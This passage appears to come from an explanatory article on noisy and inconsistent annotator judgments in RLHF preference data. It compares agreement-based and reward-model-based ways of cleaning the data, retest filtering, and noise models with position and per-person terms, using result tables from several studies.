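Metcalf and colleagues also tested whether the program learns more from pairs on which people agree. From the 200 pairs in the first round, they trained it on the 100 with the highest agreement, 100 chosen at random, or the 100 with the lowest agreement. They then measured how well the walker performed relative to one trained directly on the true reward, which would score 1:

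| Pairs used for training | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Selecting pairs with high agreement gave worse results than selecting at random in two of the three tasks, and its small advantage in the third was within one standard deviation. The pairs with the lowest agreement gave the worst results in every task, so agreement is somewhat related to quality. But a mixture of easy and hard pairs seems to have been more useful than easy pairs alone.

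The experiment provides only limited evidence about flipped answers. If 60% of people prefer one clip, a majority of 50 people will favour it about 90% of the time, so majority voting had already removed most of the random errors. A chatbot dataset with one answer per pair has much more noise left. The experiment also measured agreement between different people, and nobody judged the same pair twice. The highest and lowest of the three sets had 27 pairs in common, because the researchers had rejected 27 pairs that most people couldn't judge.

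There is more evidence for language models. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets by training Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, on each cleaned version. In the most successful method, six existing reward models voted on each pair, and the researchers removed the pair if more than half of them disagreed with its label. They also tried reversing the label instead. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model gave to the trained model's replies:

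| Dataset | No cleaning | Pairs removed | Labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Removing pairs helped in all four datasets, while reversing their labels did harm in three. Many of the other methods were worse than doing nothing, and on UltraFeedback only three of the 13 methods raised the score. Yeh and Li report that removing 20–30% of the data tends to work best, but when they removed the UltraFeedback pairs that fitted a trained reward model worst, the score fell with every increase from 10% to 40%.

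Reversing the answers should have worked well if the problem had been that they were flipped. Yeh and Li looked at 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the vote had marked as unreliable and found that many had poor prompts, such as greetings, vague questions, or requests to describe products without any product data. Both replies to such a prompt were usually generic or invented. Removing these pairs improved the set of questions, and a researcher could have done much of this filtering before paying anyone to answer them.

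The scores may also overstate how well the method works, because one reward model judged data that other reward models had selected. A language model that compared the replies directly also tended to favour removal, and its verdicts agreed well with people's on a sample of 50. But nobody knows which of the original labels were wrong, so the benchmark can't show how many good answers were lost. None of the 13 methods used retest agreement.

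### What leaves the data with the noise

Suppose 70% of annotators always choose the faster path and 30% always choose the one further from the laptop. If the researcher removes answers that conflict with the majority, the program will learn that everybody prefers speed. A filter based on retests would keep both groups, because nobody changes their answer.

Filtering annotators by retest agreement favours those who follow simple rules. Someone who always picks the shorter path will pass easily, while someone who weighs clearance against time will sometimes change her answer when the two nearly balance, and may fail even though her answers are more informative about the trade-off. People who received harder questions will also look less reliable, so comparing annotators on the same questions is safer.

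Discarding individual questions is less harmful in that it loses no evidence about which path is better. If a person chooses A once and B once, the two answers cancel. But dropping the pair does lose evidence that the gap is small. Suppose she chooses B 70% of the time and the researcher keeps a pair only if she gives the same answer twice. B then wins in 84% of the pairs that remain. In general, this filter squares the odds, which doubles every estimated gap. The ranking of the paths stays the same, but the program will assign too high a probability to the favored path in close choices. The memory-use study dropped "slightly better" answers from its tests, which carries a similar risk.

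*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers filtered workers by agreement in a 2022 project. Anthropic's researchers did not do so in their project the same year, though they banned a few workers who provided very poor data. Anthropic wanted people to interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, so disagreement was part of what the project measured. If a developer has written a detailed rule and wants people to apply it, disagreement is better evidence of error.

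The case for discarding inconsistent answers is strongest when the annotator also fails questions with obvious answers, or when the prompt gives people nothing to judge, because the researcher then has evidence of a problem besides the inconsistency. Otherwise, giving the answers a low weight is usually safer than discarding them, and keeping the original data lets someone else make a different choice later.

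### Whether a better noise model is enough

Some researchers think existing choice models can already handle inconsistent answers. A model can include a separate β for each person, an effect for each question and a term for position bias. Someone with no preference on a question then has a β of zero for that question, so her answers have no influence.

Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these models are available but argue that different kinds of inconsistency need different treatment. They would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, ask better questions when people construct their preferences, and correct the instructions or interface when people misread the task. Adding parameters to a model can't improve the questions or correct the instructions or interface. They also argue that noise models are poorly suited to errors that favour one side, such as the lower harm ratings from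 less consistent annotators, although that pattern may have another explanation, discussed earlier. Removing those annotators reportedly changed 18.6% of majority labels, but it is not yet known whether this improves a reward model.

The effect of inconsistent answers depends on how people answer when they have no preference. Suppose 30% of annotators have a preference and choose B 90% of the time, and the other 70% have none. If the second group chooses at random, B gets 62% of the answers, and the program correctly ranks B above A but underestimates the difference. If A is always on the left and 90% of the second group picks the option on the left, B gets only 34%, and collecting more answers will make the program more confident in the wrong ranking.

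A noise model with a term for position could correct this, but only if the researcher had sometimes put B on the left. Similarly, a program can learn that someone's β is zero on a question only if it has several of her answers to that question or to very similar ones, and most preference datasets have only one. The noise-model view is therefore right that a model can represent these effects, but existing data rarely allow anyone to estimate them, as Ghafouri and colleagues argue.

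Differences between people cause a similar problem. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that when annotators have different preferences, pairwise answers alone are not enough to identify how those preferences are distributed. Suppose half of one group ranks three paths A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both groups, so if each person judges only one pair, the two groups produce identical data, although the obvious compromise is B in the first group and A in the second. Asking each person to rank all three paths would reveal the difference.

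Researchers can collect better data without retesting everyone. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating a small subset of questions, though they don't know how small it can be. Adding a "can't tell" option takes even less effort. Metcalf and colleagues offered one and discarded the pairs for which it was the most common answer, at most 27 of the 200 in any round. This meant they didn't have to infer a lack of preference from inconsistent answers.
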